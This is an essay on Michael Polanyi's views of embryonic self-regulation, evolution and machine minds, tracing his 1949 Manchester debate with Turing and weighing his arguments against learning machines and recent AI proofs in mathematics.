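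Polanyi was right that embryos regulate themselves, and biologists still speak of fields, but they have since found chemical mechanisms for some of these fields. In 2005 Bruno Reversade and Edward De Robertis studied how half a frog embryo can restore the pattern of a whole one. Cells at opposite ends of the embryo release related signalling proteins. The cells at one end make more when the signal is weak and those at the other end make more when it is strong, so the pattern can re-form after a cut. When the researchers blocked production of four of these proteins, the embryo failed to regulate itself and its whole outer layer turned into nerve tissue.

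In 2022, Gianluca Amadei, Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz and colleagues reported an experiment similar to Weiss's that went much further. They mixed three types of mouse stem cell, without an egg or sperm, and some of the mixtures organised themselves into structures like an embryo of eight and a half days, with a beating heart and the beginnings of a brain. The cells were already alive, so the experiment does not show how life could start from simple chemicals, but no outside field had to arrange them. Polanyi's comparison of DNA to a blueprint also looks less apt now, because DNA contains no plan of the finished body. Genes affect which proteins each cell makes, and the cells' responses to one another produce the shape. Biologists explain this by what the parts do, and have not needed the further principle that Polanyi thought was missing.

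### Polanyi's view of evolution

Polanyi had similar doubts about natural selection. In *Personal Knowledge* he argued that accidental advantages could never add up to a new operational principle, and that evolution needed an "ordering principle". Chance events and suitable conditions might release the action of this principle but could not replace it.

The eye is a good test, because an eye with a lens works on a different principle from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated in 1994 that 1,829 steps, each changing some part by 1 per cent, could turn such a patch into an eye like a fish's. Each step would sharpen vision slightly, so selection could favour it. They estimated, on cautious assumptions, that this would take fewer than 400,000 generations. Their model does not trace the actual history of any eye, and it assumes that light-sensitive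 cells already exist, but it shows how small advantages can add up to a new way of working.

Duriez thought Polanyi had revived William Paley's argument that a watch implies a watchmaker, but had left out the watchmaker. He believed that Polanyi's machine-like organisms required a designer, and that Polanyi had no basis for his step from machines to consciousness. Duriez also misread Polanyi as arguing that natural selection could not put information into DNA. Polanyi's argument was about the bonds between the bases, and for the purposes of that argument he accepted that selection had established the sequence. Because selection can produce useful structures without foresight, such structures do not require a designer.

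Polanyi scholars dispute whether he was a vitalist, someone who believes that living things contain a special force or substance. In *That "Treacherous Footnote"*, Gulick criticises Polanyi's account of evolution, as Marjorie Grene, the philosopher who had helped Polanyi with *Personal Knowledge*, had done earlier. Gulick says Polanyi offered a false choice between a vitalistic principle and the laws of physics and chemistry. Polanyi also described the evolution of species as maturation, like the growth of an embryo. Gulick replies that an embryo inherits a programme for its development, whereas a species adapts to changing surroundings and has no adult form to grow into. He thinks the theory of complex systems could explain new levels of organisation without giving evolution a goal.

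Paksi's *In Defense of Polanyi's Understanding of Evolution* answers that Polanyi was an emergentist, someone who holds that new principles arise at higher levels of organisation without any added substance. On Paksi's reading, Polanyi accepted natural selection as necessary but not sufficient. Selection adapts a species to its present surroundings, but climates change and continents move, so selection has no direction in the long run. Paksi concludes that selection alone would produce only random change, and that the development from bacteria to human beings needs something more.

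Paksi has a fair case about the label, since Polanyi did not claim that organisms contain a non-physical substance. But in arguing for an ordering principle, he confuses having no goal with being random. A species that has evolved eyes can pass them on to its descendants, which may then evolve better ones, even if nothing in the process aims at eyes. Biologists have also added to the theory Polanyi criticised. In *Developmental Biology, Natural Selection, and the Conceptual Boundaries*, Depew and Weber discuss discoveries about how genes are regulated and how organisms respond to their surroundings as they develop. They point out that supporters of the standard theory have repeatedly incorporated research into it that at first seemed to contradict it. Paksi admits that Polanyi said so little about the ordering principle that it is hard to tell what he meant, so biologists have nothing definite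 to test.

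## Why Polanyi denied that a machine could have a mind

### The person who sees a cat

At the end of *Life's Irreducible Structure*, Polanyi used his theory of levels to explain how the mind relates to the body. His example was again a physiologist, who examines the eyes and brain of a person looking at a cat but does not see what the person sees. Polanyi concluded that "mind is the meaning of certain bodily mechanisms". He compared this with reading, in which the marks on a page convey a meaning that someone who does not know the language cannot see.

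Polanyi added that the mind harnesses the brain's mechanisms and depends on them, but that they do not determine it, so the mind is free. This does not follow from the example. He also compared the two observers to an airman, who can see the traces of a prehistoric site from above, and a pedestrian, who walks over the same ground and notices nothing. The airman knows something the pedestrian doesn't, but the marks completely determine the outline he sees. Nerve activity could likewise determine everything about the sight of the cat, even though two people know that activity in different ways. Nor does harnessing a mechanism make something free, since a clock's design, by Polanyi's own account, harnesses gravity, and nobody considers a clock free.

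The essay also describes consciousness as a faculty "which no mechanical device can possess", but Polanyi gave no argument for this there. He had argued against machine minds nearly twenty years earlier.

### The Manchester discussion of 1949

On 27 October 1949 the philosopher Dorothy Emmet brought together mathematicians, neurologists and philosophers at the University of Manchester to discuss minds and computing machines. Turing and Max Newman, the professor of pure mathematics, both attended. Polanyi had written notes for the discussion, which Blum (2010) published with the minutes in *Michael Polanyi*.

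Polanyi began by equating computing machines with formal systems, which handle symbols by exact rules and need no judgment. He knew that real machines break down and that rules can be ambiguous, but he assumed for the sake of argument that some machines and rules were perfect. Someone put a question mark in the margin beside this assumption.

His main argument came from two results in logic. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system S that is strong enough for arithmetic has a sentence G that amounts to

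G: "S cannot prove G"

Gödel's sentence G means that the formal system S cannot prove G. If S proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which would contradict G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. A mathematician who sees this can add G to the axioms, but the enlarged system has its own unprovable sentence, and the same happens with every further addition. Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent formal language of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form a version of "this sentence is false". Polanyi inferred that people can always reflect on whether what they have said is true, that no formal system can do the same, and that the mind therefore does something no machine can do. He called the argument from Gödel "conclusive".

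Newman replied that the new sentences follow a definite rule, so a machine could produce them too. Somebody had made a related point on Polanyi's notes, in handwriting that Blum thinks could be Turing's. Polanyi claimed that the procedure escapes formalisation, and the annotator objected that "we can formalize the meta-language", meaning the richer language in which people discuss the first one. Polanyi also wrote that our minds are "not similarly limited", and the annotator answered, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

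These objections are strong because a person can conclude that G is true only if she knows that S is consistent, and S itself can prove that if S is consistent, then G. She has an advantage over the machine only if she can see that S is consistent, which nobody can do for a system as complicated as a brain. Turing had given another answer in a 1947 lecture. Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, but mathematicians do make mistakes, so the theorem does not show that they can do more than a machine.

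Polanyi later conceded part of this. In a passage from *Personal Knowledge*, quoted in Gonçalves's *Can machines think?*, he granted that Turing had shown how a machine could assert new Gödelian sentences indefinitely. He now classed this as routine work, which a machine could do because people could specify the rules.

### Judgment and practice

In his notes, Polanyi also argued, without relying on Gödel, that rules do not determine how to apply them. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to bind judges to a strict application of the law, but a body of interpretation always grew up around the codes. Polanyi quoted Immanuel Kant, who had called judgment a talent that "cannot be taught, but must be practised". Polanyi inferred that nobody could build such a faculty into a machine. He also thought that machines could not make empirical discoveries, because scientists have no formal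 criteria for deciding which conclusions to accept from experience.

Kant said that people acquire judgment by practice, but a machine can practise too. Turing had said since 1947 that he wanted machines to learn from experience, and at Manchester he described purpose as "use of previous combinations plus trial and error". The programmers of a modern language model write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, as the model trains on examples. They do not write rules for telling a good answer from a bad one, and the model acquires abilities that nobody could have put into instructions.

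Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said computers would never drive cars, because driving relies on skills that people cannot put into explicit instructions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Dreyfus may have been right that nobody can write down everything a good driver knows, but engineers could let the machine learn much of it from examples.

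Whether such a machine has tacit knowledge depends on the definition. Céline Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that language models can have it in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single inner state causes it to handle all the cases under that rule. Polanyi's definition was more demanding and required a person who relies on some things in order to attend to others. But if he was arguing that machines cannot do the things people do without stated rules, tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is enough to answer him.

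### Whether anyone can specify a mind

The most important exchange at Manchester came near the end, after Turing pointed out that when he adds numbers on a blackboard, he consciously follows a method while his nerves work unconsciously by rules of their own. Polanyi took him to be suggesting that people could eventually specify the semantic function, Polanyi's name for the acts by which a person gives symbols meaning. He objected that a machine is "fully specifiable, while a mind is not".

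Turing answered that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He added that it would be impossible to find the programme in even a fairly simple machine, and that we are in the same position with the brain. As an example, his paper of the following year described a small programme he had put on the Manchester computer, which replied to any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones.

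Turing's example shows that failure to find the rules is not evidence that there are none, but it does not show that the mind has a programme. Wolfe Mays, a philosopher who attended, later complained that Turing was talking about the brain, whereas Polanyi claimed only that the mind was unspecifiable. That is a fair account of Polanyi's position, but the dispute was about whether the mind is anything more than what the brain does.

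Polanyi replied that experiments cannot decide a logical question. He said that any specification of the mind involves elements that remain unspecified. He seems to have meant that a specification consists of words or symbols that someone has to understand. But a specification of a clock also needs someone to understand it. If this makes the mind unspecifiable, it makes the clock unspecifiable too, and the contrast between minds and machines disappears.

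Polanyi's attack on Laplace makes the contrast even harder to defend. Specifying a machine could mean listing its parts and how they move. A computer is specifiable in that sense, but so is a brain, since Polanyi granted Laplace's demon a complete list of the brain's atoms. Specifying a machine could also mean stating the principles by which it works, which Polanyi insisted cannot be learned from a list of atoms, even for a watch. A watchmaker can state these principles, but the engineers of a language model often cannot say how it reached a particular answer, even though they can list every weight and every step of arithmetic. Turing expected this, writing in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little of what went on inside it.

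### A machine and the person who uses it

Polanyi developed his argument about meaning after the Manchester discussion. Mullins (2023), in *Notes on Polanyi's 1954 Lecture "Rules of Rightness"*, traces it through "The Hypothesis of Cybernetics", a three-page article of 1951, to a lecture in Chicago where Polanyi called the mind "inherently unformalizable". Polanyi gave the fullest version in *Personal Knowledge*, where he argued that a formal system works only if someone recognises its symbols and knows what they mean, takes its axioms to assert something, and accepts its proofs as proofs. For example, if a man enters 7 × 8 on a calculator and the display lights up in the shape of 56, he reads the shape as a number and trusts it as the answer. Formal rules can reduce the work a person has to do, but Polanyi thought it nonsensical to try to eliminate that work.

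Polanyi drew the general conclusion that "a machine is a machine only for someone who relies on it", which Blum (2009) puts at the centre of his reading in *The Immortality of the Intellect Revived*. The machine's purpose belongs to its user. Polanyi applied the same analysis to a neurologist who draws up a mechanical model of a patient's brain. The neurologist uses the model to attribute intellectual purposes to the patient, but these are not the workings of the patient's own mind.

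This comparison undermines his argument. The patient has a mind, whatever purposes the neurologist attributes to her. So a person can treat something as a mechanism, and supply purposes for it, while it has purposes of its own. The fact that a computer serves its user's purposes therefore doesn't show that it has none itself, just as a guide dog has its own purposes while serving its owner's.

Goodman (2003), in *The Tacit Dimension*, defends Polanyi's view that the symbols in a computer get their meaning from the people who use them. Goodman argues that words have meaning because speakers have an embodied awareness of the world, which they can never put fully into words. This is a reason to doubt that a machine that only manipulates symbols understands them, but it less clearly rules out every machine. Goodman allows that a "semantic engine" might be possible if its processing were connected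 to the tacit context that gives symbols their meaning. A robot that learned words while handling things would at least be a candidate.

### Why Polanyi dismissed Turing's test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to identify the machine. Gonçalves argues that the Manchester debates led Turing to propose this game. Turing had previously favoured chess as a test of machine intelligence, and on Gonçalves's account he turned to conversation partly because Polanyi objected that a machine could play chess by specified rules. This is plausible, but chess does not appear in the October minutes, and Polanyi's remark about it comes from a book he published eight years after Turing's paper.

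In a footnote to *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi rejected Turing's test, which he described as the question of whether a machine could "deceive us as to its own nature" as well as a person could. If a machine is only ever someone's instrument, fooling an interrogator does not change what it is. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that interrogators who chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to act like a human, picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time.

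Polanyi was right that deception does not prove thought, and five minutes of small talk is weak evidence that a machine thinks. But Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". People judge whether strangers understand something in much the same way. At Manchester, Polanyi said that accepting someone as a person means accepting that they have functions nobody has specified. His only reason for denying that a long and searching conversation could ever justify accepting a machine in this way was that it is a machine.

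### How much the argument owes to the attack on Laplace

Polanyi ends his notes of 1949 by denying "mechanical determinism". He argues that either the brain works as a machine and does not determine the mind, or it determines the mind and must then obey laws that nobody has yet conceived. He reached this conclusion from his claims about formal systems and judgment, not from anything about atoms, and the notes do not mention Laplace.

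Polanyi's later argument that physics and chemistry do not explain machines does not show that machines lack minds. If a clock and a mind are both irreducible to physics, irreducibility cannot distinguish them. To deny that a computer could think, he needed two further premises. The first is that machines can be fully specified and minds cannot. This is doubtful for the reasons Turing gave, and machines that learn have made it more so. The second is that only a person can give symbols meaning. Polanyi supported this by describing how people use machines, which leaves open whether a machine could ever mean something by its own symbols.

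### Newman's question and the mathematics of 2026

Newman thought that logic could not settle the dispute and that people should investigate it experimentally. He said the interesting question was whether a machine could produce Gödel's original paper, which seemed to need "an original set of syntheses". Today's models have trained on texts that explain Gödel's theorem, so reproducing it would show little, and proving new theorems is a better test.

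On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem that one of its Claude models had found. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains the background. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation T has a vector v that it only rescales:

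Tv = λv

where λ is a number. The line through v is then an invariant subspace, because T sends every point on the line to a point on the same line. In infinitely many dimensions there may be no such vector. For example, the transformation

(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) → (0, x₁, x₂, …)

does not rescale any vector. It still has an invariant subspace, since it sends every list that begins with 0 to another list that begins with 0. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded transformation of a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional space with lengths and angles, must leave some smaller closed subspace invariant, apart from the zero point. Claude constructed one that does not.

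AI is also contributing to much other mathematics. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, have doubled in some areas in less than a year. The study acknowledges that the value of the AI contributions is hard to measure, but a solution to a problem that people had failed to solve for decades is plainly a discovery.

Claude's counterexample therefore refutes Polanyi's claim that discovery requires a faculty no machine can have, which he repeated in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* when he wrote that "discovery must be arrived at by the tacit powers of the mind". A follower of Polanyi could say that the models have tacit powers of some kind, or that mathematics needs them less than he thought, but would still have to accept that machines make discoveries.

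Some people doubt that the discoveries are creative. *Si la IA resuelve por sí sola problemas complejos* (2026), an AFP report in El Comercio, relayed the judgment that an OpenAI model's solution to a famous problem about fluid flow showed no creative leap. This bears on Newman's question because Gödel not only answered a question others had posed but also found a way to express statements about arithmetic's proofs within arithmetic itself. But a proof can settle a hard problem without opening a new field, and most human discoveries do not open one either.

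Mathematics also involves choosing and interpreting problems. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how the mathematician Thomas Bloom compiled a list of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of which AI systems have since attempted. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Turing had noticed the importance of such work before he debated Polanyi. In a 1939 paper, which Blum quotes, he said he was leaving out the "most important faculty", the one that distinguishes interesting topics from others.

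The checking of Claude's proof illustrates what Polanyi called the semantic function. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the website Go Check Yourself reports that three separate programs accepted every step of the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. But such programs check only that the steps follow from the rules, not that the theorem answers the question mathematicians had been asking. The auditors therefore traced the definitions to confirm that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces and not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

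Polanyi would have said that only a person could compare a piece of ordinary mathematics with its version in Lean. That is risky as a claim about ability, since AI systems already translate between the two. His deeper claim was that a machine that compared the two versions perfectly would still not mean anything by either of them. No theorem a machine proves can settle that, because Polanyi could always say the meaning came from the people who read the proof.
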